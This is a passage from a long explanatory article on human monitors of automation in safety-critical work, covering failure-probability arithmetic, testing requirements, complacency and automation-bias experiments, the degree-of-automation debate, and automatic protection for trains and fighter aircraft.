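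The whole arrangement includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator and whatever equipment the operator uses to stop the hazard. Suppose that on a given demand the sensor fails with a probability of 0.02, the alarm with 0.01, the operator with 0.05 and the valve with 0.02. The chance that at least one of them fails is about 0.097, so the arrangement barely achieves the factor of 10 even with an operator who responds correctly 19 times out of 20.

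This also limits how much automation can reduce the risk. Suppose the company replaces the alarm and the operator with a controller that fails once in 1,000 demands but keeps the sensor and the valve. The overall failure probability falls from about 0.097 to 0.041. The controller fails one-fiftieth as often as the operator did, but the risk falls by only a little more than half because most of the remaining risk comes from the sensor and the valve. Even after an accident in which the operator missed an alarm, it might make sense for the company to buy a second sensor next.

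The Energy Institute accepts that a fully automatic system would eliminate the operator's errors in responding. It still sees reasons to include an operator in some cases, such as when an automatic response would create a greater risk than the one it removes.

### When a human monitor lowers the risk

Many systems use a machine to do the task and a human monitor to catch its failures. To compare this pair with the machine alone, three probabilities are needed:

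- *q* is the probability that the automation fails on a demand.
- *m* is the probability that the human monitor misses such a failure, or notices too late.
- *o* is the probability of a wrong override, meaning that the monitor stops or defeats automation that was acting correctly.

The pair can fail in two ways. Either the automation fails and the monitor misses it, which has probability *qm*, or the automation works and the monitor defeats it, which has probability (1 − *q*)*o*. The pair's total failure probability is therefore *qm* + (1 − *q*)*o*, while the automation alone fails with probability *q*. Removing the human helps only if the first figure is larger than the second:

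*qm* + (1 − *q*)*o* > *q*

Subtracting *qm* from both sides gives

(1 − *q*)*o* > *q*(1 − *m*)

The left side is the share of demands on which the monitor causes a failure, and the right side is the share on which the monitor prevents one. The break-even value of *o* is *q*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *q*).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the automation fails on 1 demand in 100 and the monitor misses 60 percent of its failures, so *q* = 0.01 and *m* = 0.6. In 10,000 demands the automation fails 100 times, and the monitor corrects 40 of those failures. If the monitor also wrongly overrides the automation on more than 40 of the 9,900 demands where it works, the pair is worse than the automation alone. The break-even value of *o* is therefore 40 / 9,900, or about 0.004. With a monitor who misses only 10 percent of failures, it rises to 90 / 9,900, or about 0.009.

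So a monitor who misses most failures can still be worth having if wrong overrides are rare. But as the automation improves, the monitor has fewer failures to catch. If the automation fails only once in 10,000 demands and the monitor still misses 60 percent of failures, the break-even value falls to about 0.00004, or one wrong override in 25,000 demands. Few people could claim an error rate that low, and the claim would be very hard to check.

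People do sometimes override a system wrongly, as when the crew at Überlingen followed the controller instead of their collision-avoidance system. Yet human reliability methods are weakest at estimating *o*. Bell and Swain say that most of the errors they analyse are failures to follow a written or spoken instruction, and that analysts only occasionally consider actions outside the procedures. Switching off a working system because it seems to be misbehaving is often an action of the second kind. They assume that someone who deliberately departs from a procedure believes the alternative is safer, cheaper or more efficient, or believes the procedure is unnecessary. Telling people to be careful is therefore unlikely to prevent a wrong override when they believe overriding is safer.

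If the estimate of *o* could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, an estimate of 0.004 means the true value could be anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.04. With *q* = 0.01 and *m* = 0.6, the low end clearly favours keeping the monitor and the high end clearly favours removing it. The calculation then can't settle whether to remove the monitor, but it does show that *o* is the number to measure.

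A designer can also reduce *o* without removing anyone. If a train driver can apply the brakes at any time but cannot release them once the automatic brake has acted, the driver can't cancel a correct stop. Then *o* is zero for that function, and a driver who catches even a few failures to brake is a net gain. However, the driver can't cancel a needless stop either.

### Spurious actions and what they cost

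A spurious action is an automatic intervention when none was needed, such as the tank's valve closing at a normal level. The break-even formula omits spurious actions because it covers only demands, and a spurious action happens when there is no demand. An analyst can include them by returning to the expected loss and using the pair's error rates in place of the machine's.

In the tank example, if a spurious stop costs £10,000, the machine alone has an expected loss of £300 per filling, of which £100 comes from overflows and £200 from spurious stops. Suppose a monitor is added who misses 60 percent of the machine's failures and wrongly overrides it on 1 percent of demands, but cancels 80 percent of the spurious stops before they cost anything. The pair fails on 1.59 percent of demands instead of 1 percent, so the loss from overflows rises to £159, while the loss from spurious stops falls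 to £40. The total is £199, about a third less than before, although the tank overflows more often.

A plant manager who wants to save money would keep this monitor, while an investigator who wants to prevent overflows would not, even if they agreed on every number in the calculation. The conflict is less clear-cut where a spurious action is dangerous, as it was on the Boeing 737 MAX, because a monitor who cancels it also saves lives.

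The example also assumes an unusually discerning monitor, who cancels 80 percent of the false stops and only 1 percent of the real ones. The machine's error rates produce about 20 needless stops for each necessary one, and somebody who has cancelled 20 in a row may cancel the next without looking. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes this problem for warning systems. When hazards are rare, a designer who wants few misses has to accept many false alarms.

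Designers can trade one kind of error for the other by changing the threshold at which the machine acts. If it closes the valve at a lower level, it misses fewer overflows but makes more spurious stops. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, model a human and an automatic monitor who watch partly related, noisy information. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the machine the best balance of detections and false alarms on its own. Sorkin and Woods find that this threshold is not the best for the pair, whose performance depends heavily on how the person responds to the machine. A machine tuned to work with a human monitor may therefore need a different threshold when it works alone, and its record with the monitor is weaker evidence of how it would perform alone.

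The best choice can even change within a few seconds. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes his mathematical analysis of an engine failure during take-off. The standard rule is to stop if the engine fails below the take-off's decision speed, called V1, and above it to continue, get airborne and make an emergency landing. The pilots have only a second or two to recognise the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin to act. The model allows for false alerts, for pilots who misread the situation, and for consequences whose severity depends on the circumstances.

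Inagaki compared the expected losses once an alert had sounded and found that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the decision. Far below V1, the pilot should have the authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, who should have it depends on the situation.

He also considered leaving the decision to the pilot at all speeds. According to the model, this would require a better display, showing "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", because the same failure calls for opposite responses below and above V1. But in experiments with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority switched between the pilot and the computer. This is a rather strong argument for automation, but only for a brief part of the take-off.

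### How much testing a claim needs

A supplier may claim that its automation fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100. The supplier can support this claim by counting demands on which the automation worked. If the true failure probability is *q* and the demands are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *q*) to the power *n*. For *q* = 0.01, this falls just below 5 percent at 299 demands. So about 300 demands without a failure support the claim at 95 percent confidence.

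The confidence level means that a system with a failure probability of 0.01 or more would pass such a trial at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the claim is true. If twenty suppliers each tested a system that fails on exactly 1 demand in 100, about one would probably pass.

The number of failure-free demands needed to support a claimed failure probability is about 3 divided by that probability, so a claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000. If one failure occurs during the trial, a claim of 1 in 100 needs about 470 demands instead of 300. An airline would need about 15 million flights without a fatal accident to show by counting alone that a pilotless aircraft was at least as safe as the jets in Holbrook and colleagues' figure of 2 in 10 million.

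Real demands can also be slow to arrive. A tank that comes close to overflowing once a year would take 300 years to produce 300 demands, although a company with 100 identical tanks could collect them in three. Tests can supply the rest if they resemble real demands. If a technician presses a test button that closes the valve, the test says nothing about whether the sensor would have noticed the rising fuel. (How often to test is a separate question, since a fault can appear the day after a successful test.)

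The same arithmetic applies to people. In *Lessons Learned on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, Forester, Lois and colleagues report on a study that compared the methods' predictions with how real nuclear crews performed in a simulator. The crews dealt with a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater, the water supplied to the steam generators. Such studies can show whether a method correctly identifies the difficult tasks, but they can't confirm very small error probabilities. If 14 crews attempt a task and all succeed, the true failure probability could still be as high as 19 percent at the same confidence level.

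Showing that a monitor makes a wrong override on fewer than 0.4 percent of demands, the break-even figure from earlier, would take about 750 demands with no wrong overrides. Estimating *m* is even harder in normal operation, because only the demands on which the automation fails provide data. If it fails on 1 demand in 100, observing a monitor's response to 50 failures takes about 5,000 demands. Experimenters avoid this problem by making the automation fail on purpose, but their participants may be more alert than someone who has done the job for ten years.

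All of this assumes that the system tested is the system in use. A software update can introduce a new fault, and 300 successes with the old version can't reveal it. Strictly, the count starts again at zero after an update. In practice, engineers may be able to show that an update affects only the colour of a display, in which case most of the old evidence still applies. But that conclusion depends on their understanding of the design, and it is harder to defend when the update changes how the machine interprets its sensors.

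A change in conditions weakens the evidence in the same way. A valve might always work in mild weather but fail half the time in frost. A company that tests it 300 times over a summer will record no failures. If 1 in 20 real demands happens in frost, the true failure probability is 0.025, two and a half times the limit the trial seemed to support. Another 3,000 summer tests would make that limit look about ten times lower, but the true probability would still be 0.025. A few dozen tests in winter would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

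### Unknown hazards, shared errors and disputed costs

The formulas cover only the hazards somebody thought to include. An operator may smell a leak that no sensor was installed to detect, or hear that a pump sounds wrong. Such rescues don't appear in *m*, which describes only how the monitor handles the automation's known failures. Suppose 1 demand in 1,000 is of a kind nobody foresaw, the automation fails on all of these, and a person copes with half. In every 10,000 demands, keeping the person then prevents 5 failures that the original calculation left out. That is small compared with the 40 rescues in the first example, but it would be most of the benefit if the automation failed on only 1 foreseen demand in 10,000. Nobody can measure the rate of unforeseen demands in advance, and earlier surprises are only a rough guide.

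Even for known hazards, an analyst can easily use the wrong value of *m*, which has to be the probability that the monitor misses a problem that the automation has also missed. Suppose a driver overlooks 5 percent of obstacles in ordinary driving and an automatic brake overlooks 1 percent. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both overlook 1 obstacle in 2,000. But the brake may fail mostly in fog, when the driver can't see well either. If the driver overlooks 60 percent of the obstacles that the brake has missed, both overlook 12 in 2,000. A single faulty sensor that feeds both the automation and the monitor's display also makes them fail together more often than multiplying their ordinary rates suggests. This is an example of common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards that are supposed to be independent.

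People also disagree about what to count as a drawback. Inagaki describes a computer simulation in which Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) studied how operators and automation could share the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube. On average, the crew finished fastest when the automation acted unless the operator vetoed it within a limited time, but the operator's mental workload was lowest when the automation acted and then informed the operator. Choosing between the two arrangements requires deciding how many seconds of delay a lighter workload is worth, which the simulation can't determine.

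With accidents, the losses often fall on different people. The company pays for a needless stop, but an explosion may hurt the neighbours. An expected value also treats a hundred accidents that kill one person each as equal to one accident that kills a hundred, though many people would not consider them equal. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. One familiar alternative in decision theory is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule ignores how likely that outcome is, so it can justify spending almost any amount to guard against a very unlikely danger.

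If the parties can't agree on a cost, they can still calculate the value at which the decision would change. In the first tank example, they need to agree only on whether a needless stop costs more or less than £47,000, which they may be able to determine from the plant's production records alone.

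## How well people monitor and take over from automation

Whether a human monitor is worth keeping depends largely on *m*, the probability that the monitor misses an automation failure. Psychologists estimate *m* by having people watch an automated system, making the system fail, and counting how many miss the failure.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an early experiment on how well people monitor automation. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout. For others, it switched between low and high every 10 minutes.

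After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. The researchers called this automation complacency, which means checking automation less than its real failure rate warrants, usually after long reliable service. But some people in the constant group had a routine that was always poor, so high reliability can't be the whole explanation. People may stop reconsidering a machine that always behaves the same way.

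When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability no longer made a difference. So they could see the failures, but missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and explained complacency in terms of attention. It appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it.

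It is often sensible to check reliable equipment less frequently. If a pump controller fails once a year, an operator who checks it every ten seconds is neglecting something else. To show that an operator who missed a failure was complacent, an investigator therefore has to work out how often a careful person with the same workload would have checked. This is hard to judge fairly once everybody knows the controller failed.

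The sessions lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought people could watch a quiet display effectively. They therefore provide little evidence about whether giving monitors nothing else to do would help in the seventh hour of a shift.

### Following wrong advice

Some automation gives advice, such as a diagnosis of a fault, and a person decides whether to follow it. Automation bias is the tendency to let such advice replace or outweigh other available information. It can lead to an omission error, in which the person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, or a commission error, in which the person follows wrong advice.

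Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 56 engineering students on a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally ran by itself, but when a fault occurred, the student had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. The students also had two smaller jobs, recording carbon dioxide readings every minute and clicking an icon whenever it appeared.

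The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. The first worked without help. The second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, the third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth had one that carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The students trained for one day and did the experiment on another. The researchers told those with an aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

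The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly, and the students who had it ordered the correct repair nearly every time, compared with about 91 percent of the time for those without it. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43 percent) followed it. Of the 14 students without one, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Laziness explains only some of these errors. The simulation hid each reading until the student clicked on it, so the researchers could see who had checked what. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect the error. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. Only the students who caught it slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid.

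Accident investigators may be able to tell from a computer log that an operator opened the right display, but not that the operator took in what was on it. After a second experiment, Manzey and his colleagues distinguished three kinds of error. A person may fail to check everything, notice the contradiction but trust the machine anyway, or look at the contradictory reading without taking it in. A rule requiring operators to open three displays before confirming would help only with the first.

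The experiment gives a value of 0.43 for *m*, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a control room. The students were new to the aid, and this was its first error. Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with the same simulation, in which the share of participants who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21 to 75 percent. Since the figure varies this much among people doing nearly the same task, a standard value for a train or a refinery is unlikely.

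The convention for process plants lets a company assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten. But an alarm alerts the operator to a problem, while a machine's wrong diagnosis makes the problem look settled. A company that relies on somebody to check a machine's conclusions would need separate evidence before claiming the same failure rate.

The machine's errors may not be obvious, either. Tan and colleagues describe automation whose reliability declines without any signal, so the operator has to infer the change from a few scattered mistakes, some of them due to chance. Suppose a diagnostic aid is normally wrong once in 100 cases, and a worn sensor makes it wrong once in 20. After 20 cases, the operator will have seen one error on average. That is weak evidence of a change, because an aid working normally would also make at least one error in 20 cases about 18 percent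 of the time.

### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

The degree of automation is how much of the sensing, analysis, decision-making and action a machine does. Many researchers expect that a higher degree of automation makes things go better when the machine works and worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them helped to write. It combines 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The original papers rarely reported effect sizes in a usable form, so the team ranked the systems within each experiment, first from least to most automated and then by how well people performed with them. Two systems shared a rank if the difference between them was not statistically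 significant.

Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Three systems make three pairs. Tau is 1 if the more automated system did better in every pair and −1 if it did worse in every pair. If it did better in two pairs and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Ties require an adjustment. The team calculated tau for each experiment and then averaged the results.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
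|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state the system is in and what it is likely to do next. All three averages differ from zero in the expected direction by more than chance would readily explain. They measure how consistently performance rose or fell with automation, but not by how much. A tau of −0.337 could come from people taking two seconds longer or losing control completely.

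The benefit in normal operation is the best supported of the three results. The harm after a failure is less consistent. Manual performance got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments, hardly changed in three and improved in one. Situation awareness declined in five of eleven, stayed the same in four and improved in two. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

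The team also looked separately at six experiments comparing automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also chooses or recommends what to do. Moving from the first kind to the second, tau was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a failure. Their explanation is that people remember what they have worked out for themselves better than what they are told. A pilot needs to know the state of the aircraft to choose each action, but can manage without that knowledge if a machine makes the choice, until the machine fails.

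An experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), which Manzey and colleagues describe, gives some direct support for this. Pilots in a simulator had to deal with ice forming on either the wings or the tail, which require different responses. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something didn't fit. Performance dropped more with the aid that recommended a response.

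The figure of −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks. The individual results suggest that only two of the six experiments tested a return to manual control, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. In one of them, the life-support experiment, every group had to work without an aid at the end. The students who had received only diagnoses and those who had also received recommended actions controlled the system better than they had at the start. Only the students whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse.

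In that experiment, the damage appeared when the machine began to act, one step later than the proposed boundary. The three aids also led to similar rates of commission errors, at 43, 50 and 36 percent, although groups of 14 are too small to reveal anything but a large difference. People plausibly lose touch with a process when they stop making choices about it, but exactly how much a designer can automate before that happens is still uncertain.

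### The dispute over professional crews

Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks, which leaves open whether the trade-off also affects professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews followed realistic procedures with a computerised system that could take over more or less of the work. Their situation awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

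Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the computerised system that helped the crews never failed. The fault was in the plant, where a valve did not close. The lumberjack effect occurs when people lose help they have come to rely on, and these crews kept it throughout. One would expect a system that helps people manage faults to keep helping when a fault occurs.

They also objected that the researchers had measured situation awareness by asking operators how important various plant readings were in a given situation. An operator may know that the position of a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. They added that eight crews in each condition were perhaps too few to detect an effect on how crews handled failures, and that the crews' own ratings suggested they felt less involved at higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect would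 predict.

The objection about the number of crews explains the results in which nothing changed, but not the rise in situation awareness. The argument about that rise depends on whether the questionnaire measured the right thing. The criticism about the valve is stronger, but it also limits what the critics can claim, because power station operators have to deal with broken valves as well as broken software. If more automation helps crews with broken valves but hurts them with broken software, its overall effect depends on how often each happens.

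Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked professionals in realistic settings and say that the question remains open. Jamieson and Skraaning say their scepticism comes from about twenty years of realistic simulator studies. They say they would rather help designers with prototypes and experiments than with models that may not predict much.

The argument resumed in 2024, when Skraaning and Jamieson used three aviation events to argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly. A machine can do exactly what its designers specified and still mislead its operators, for example by entering a mode they don't expect. In one of the 15 commentaries the journal published, Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, again rejected the nuclear results because of the study's methods. Skraaning and Jamieson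 answered that her objection would apply to any study in the field, because nobody has a sufficiently validated measure of situation awareness for process control.

Several commentators agreed that experiments should use more realistic failures. In many experiments, the automation suddenly stops or makes errors at random. Real automation often fails in recognisable circumstances, such as bad weather or an unusual route, and experienced operators may learn to expect failures then. Experiments could therefore underestimate professionals, but they could also overestimate them because people in a laboratory expect something to happen.

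Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, studied another realistic workplace, railway signalling, and compared levels of automation for the people who route trains. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, both in normal running and during disruption, and performance varied least from person to person at the highest level. They call this a strong case for automation, but add that a medium level could bring much of the benefit at lower cost. Their results don't settle the dispute either, because a disrupted timetable is not the same as a failure of the machine that sets the routes.

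### Taking over, and the loss of skill

People taking over from automation must do more than notice that it has failed. NASA training slides on why people cope badly with automation failures list noticing that something is wrong separately from understanding what it is, and include de-skilling as a further problem. These problems need different remedies. A louder alarm could help a pilot notice that the autopilot has disconnected, but it won't help the pilot work out why the aircraft is banking or remember how to level it.

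In the life-support experiment, only three 40-minute blocks separated the students' first attempt at manual control from their last. In that time, those who kept operating the controls improved, and those who let the aid do it did not. The students who relied on the aid had only just learned the task, so they had mostly missed a chance to get better. For an airline pilot with 10,000 hours of experience, the question is instead whether an old skill survives without use.

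In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they used and grading how well they flew. The pilots were mostly still good at scanning their instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who said their minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

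Bainbridge worried about both kinds of skill, and the pilots' results partly support her concern. They also complicate the usual recommendation that pilots fly by hand more often, which the NTSB made after the Asiana accident. A pilot who steers by hand while the computer still displays the route is practising the skill that held up fairly well. To practise the weaker skills, the pilot would also have to turn off the map, which is better done in a simulator than with passengers aboard. However, the sample of sixteen pilots was small, and the researchers compared their skills at only one point in time. Following the same pilots for ten years would show more directly how automation affects their skills.

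### Remedies for poor monitoring

The easiest remedy is to tell people to be careful. In the life-support experiment, the researchers told everybody with an aid to check its diagnoses, and 43 percent still followed its wrong diagnosis. A warning may have some effect, since an unwarned group might have done worse, but it does not solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that instructions and training could not prevent automation bias.

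Experiencing a failure seems to encourage people to check automation more than instructions do. In the earlier life-support experiments, people who had seen the aid fail during training were less inclined to rely on it without checking. Manzey and colleagues found in their second experiment that a failure affected people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. A company could deliberately make the automation err under safe conditions. Airport security staff already experience something similar when a computer inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

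Planted failures also make *m* quicker to measure. Measuring it from real failures can take thousands of demands, but 50 planted ones give an estimate within weeks, provided that they resemble real failures and the monitor can't tell them apart. If the monitor misses 20 of the 50, the true value of *m* is probably between about 0.26 and 0.55. That range is wide, but without a measurement the company would be relying on an optimistic guess.

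A monitor who meets many planted failures may become too suspicious and start rejecting correct advice, which increases *o*, the probability of a wrong override. A test that counts only the failures caught would show this as an improvement, so companies need to count wrong overrides in the same test.

Another remedy is to give the task back to the operator from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model of how people behave with automation, and describes this remedy as already supported by experiments. Returning control keeps the operator in practice and makes the automated task worth attending to again. But the operator will make errors during the manual periods. If the machine fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the person on 1 in 100, then giving the person a tenth of the demands raises the overall failure rate from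 10 to 19 in 10,000, before counting any benefit. The remedy makes most sense where a manual error is easy to correct, or in a simulator.

Designers can also make the automation show what it is doing and why, which researchers call transparency. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that it helped with automation of individual components, but their third experiment, on automation that took over carrying out procedures, did not reproduce the benefit. They advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts more like an independent agent. Transparency may therefore help least with the automation that most needs monitoring. The meta-analysis team also found no link between better displays and better handling of failures, though they had too few experiments to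 rule one out.

The remaining option is to automate less, leaving the operator to choose and carry out the actions. The meta-analysis team recommend this if taking over after a failure is a serious concern, though they found no degree of automation that brings the benefits without drawbacks. In the life-support experiment, students took about 28 seconds to order the right repair when they had to act on the diagnosis themselves, and about 21 seconds when the aid did this for them. The seven-second difference may not matter in a refinery, but it is most of the time that the train driver in the earlier example has before braking must begin.

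### What this means for keeping a monitor

Advocates of full automation sometimes argue that because people monitor machines badly, removing the people would be safer. The life-support experiment is a good test of this argument because its human monitors did so badly.

The 42 students with an aid received 42 wrong diagnoses and 756 correct ones in total. If the aid had ordered every repair alone, all 42 wrong diagnoses would have led to wrong repairs. The students caught 24 of them and missed the other 43 percent. They would have done worse than the aid alone only if they had ordered wrong repairs after more than 24 of the 756 correct diagnoses, or about 3 percent. They ordered the correct repair after nearly all of the correct diagnoses, so the students and the aid together probably made fewer wrong repairs than the aid would have made alone.

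Students with an aid also made fewer errors overall than students without one, averaging about 0.4 errors each across 19 faults, compared with about 1.7. The unaided students did far better on the last fault, the only one on which the aid misled people. Of the 19 faults, only that one would have led to an accident report.

These results depend on the aid being wrong once in 19 times. If the aid hardly ever failed, the break-even rate for wrong overrides would be far too low to check in an experiment with 756 correct diagnoses, even if the person monitoring it never got bored.

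In practice, *m* probably gets worse as automation improves, because a monitor who rarely sees a failure has less reason to look for one. This is unlikely to cancel out the improvement. Suppose that engineers reduce failures from 1 in 100 demands to 1 in 1,000, and that the share the monitor misses doubles as a result, from 40 to 80 percent. Missed failures still fall from 40 to 8 in every 10,000 demands. That is a fivefold reduction, though it would have been tenfold if the monitor had not become more complacent. Even if the monitor missed every failure after the improvement, there would be only 10 in every 10,000 demands.

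The experiments on returning to manual control all compare ways of sharing a task between a person and a machine, so the trend they found can't be extended to a machine that works alone. How well such a machine handles its own failure depends on its design, especially on whether it can reach a safe state by itself. If a driverless train stops when its sensors fail, an inattentive attendant may add little. An aircraft that loses its sensors has to keep flying, and a pilot who is slow to understand the problem may still be the only one who can solve it.

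Poor monitoring does justify the more limited conclusion that a company shouldn't count on a monitor it hasn't tested. Suppose a railway's automation fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and the railway assumes that an attendant will catch nine failures in ten. It expects 1 uncorrected failure in 100,000 demands and decides that it doesn't need a second sensor. If the attendant actually misses 43 percent of failures, more than four will go uncorrected. Removing the attendant would raise that number to ten, unless the attendant often interferes when the automation is right. A second sensor might reduce the number, with or without an attendant.

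## Automatic protection for trains, aircraft, tanks and pipelines

With automatic protection, the machine monitors the person, whereas in the monitoring experiments the person monitored the machine. The main difficulty is setting the limit at which the machine intervenes. It has to act early enough to prevent the accident, but if it acts too early, it interferes with people who have everything under control, and they will look for ways to switch it off.

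### Trains: positive train control

The NTSB began asking for equipment like positive train control after two commuter trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. By its own count, it later investigated more than 150 accidents that such equipment could have prevented, in which more than 300 people died. Congress made the recommendation law in response to the Chatsworth collision.

The railways then took twelve years to install it. Congress set a deadline of the end of 2015 and later extended it. In December 2017, a passenger train near DuPont, Washington, entered a 30 mph curve at 78 mph and derailed, killing three people. The system was not yet operating on that line. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, wrote in a 2024 proposal, *Positive Train Control Systems*, that the equipment has generally governed traffic on the main lines covered by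 the law, nearly 59,000 route miles, since the end of 2020.

The law requires the system to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, unauthorised entry into work zones, and movements through a switch set the wrong way. A computer on the locomotive stores a map of the line with its slopes and speed limits. It works out the train's position from satellite signals and the turning of the wheels, and receives information by radio about how far the train may go. From this it calculates a braking curve, which gives, for each remaining distance, the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time.

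The earlier example, in which a train at 30 metres per second needed 600 metres to stop, assumed level track and brakes that work instantly. A more realistic formula is

stopping distance = *v*² / 2*a* + *vt*

where *v* is the speed, *a* is the braking rate on that slope and *t* is the time the brakes take to build up force. Suppose the track falls by 1 metre in 100, which reduces the braking rate from 0.75 to about 0.65 metres per second every second, and the brakes need 4 seconds to build up. The train now needs 692 + 120 = 812 metres. Turning the formula round gives the permitted speed at shorter distances, about 20 metres per second at 400 metres from the signal and 9 at 100 metres. The computer warns the driver when the train gets close to the curve. If the driver doesn't slow down, it applies the brakes.

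The least certain number is the braking rate. A freight train may have a hundred wagons with unequal loads and some weak brakes, and the computer can't measure how well the brakes work together until they are applied. It therefore has to assume a fairly low rate. If the true rate is 0.65 but the computer assumes 0.5, it will brake 1,020 metres from the signal, about 200 metres earlier than necessary, and before a competent driver who planned to brake at 900 metres.

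These unnecessary stops are the main form of spurious action on a railway. They delay the train and the ones behind it, so railways have reason to want less cautious formulas. They seldom endanger anyone, although hard braking can occasionally derail a long, unevenly loaded freight train. The bigger objection to the equipment was its cost, which the FRA's own analysis for the original 2010 rule put at roughly twenty times the value of the accidents it would prevent. By then, Congress had already decided to require the equipment.

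Many rail accidents would still happen even with a perfect system, because it doesn't detect a car stuck on a level crossing or a person on the track. A later FRA rule also exempts some low-risk freight track and some unequipped freight trains that work around yards.

Automatic protection has a less obvious gap under "restricted speed", a rule for places where another train may be on the track ahead. The driver has to go slowly enough to stop within half the distance he can see. The equipment can enforce a maximum speed, but it usually can't detect exactly where the train ahead ends, so the driver still has to stop short of it himself. In 2026 the FRA issued a safety advisory after seven recent accidents in which drivers broke this rule, especially in areas with positive train control, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Feds Let Florida Trains Run with Broken Crash-Prevention Computers*.

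The equipment also has to be working. At the start of a trip, the locomotive's computer sometimes fails to connect to the rest of the system or load its data. In its 2024 proposal, the FRA acknowledged that its existing rules did not deal adequately with such failures or with temporary shutdowns for repairs. In a common-cause failure on December 5, 2025, two Florida railroads, Brightline and Florida East Coast, briefly lost the protection when their central servers went down, according to an FRA notice.

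According to FRA's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance*, railroads must regularly report how often the equipment fails to start, how often crews disable it, how often it malfunctions, and which part was at fault. The share of trips without protection limits the benefit. If the system is off on 1 trip in 200, and drivers err equally often on all trips, it will miss at least 1 error in 200 however good its braking curve is. Such a system would still be a large improvement for a railway that used to rely entirely on its drivers.

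Railroads also report how often the system intervenes, but not every intervention prevents an accident. Without it, the driver might have braked two seconds later, and most trains that pass a red signal don't hit anything. A more cautious braking curve increases the share of interventions that didn't prevent an accident.

### Fighter aircraft: acting at the last moment

According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, three-quarters of deaths in the F-16 fighter come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. A pilot may black out in a tight turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target to notice the ground approaching. Warnings don't help much in these situations, and are useless if the pilot is unconscious.

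The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. The system compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain and continuously predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard. It flies the manoeuvre only when that path is about to touch a thin safety margin above the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

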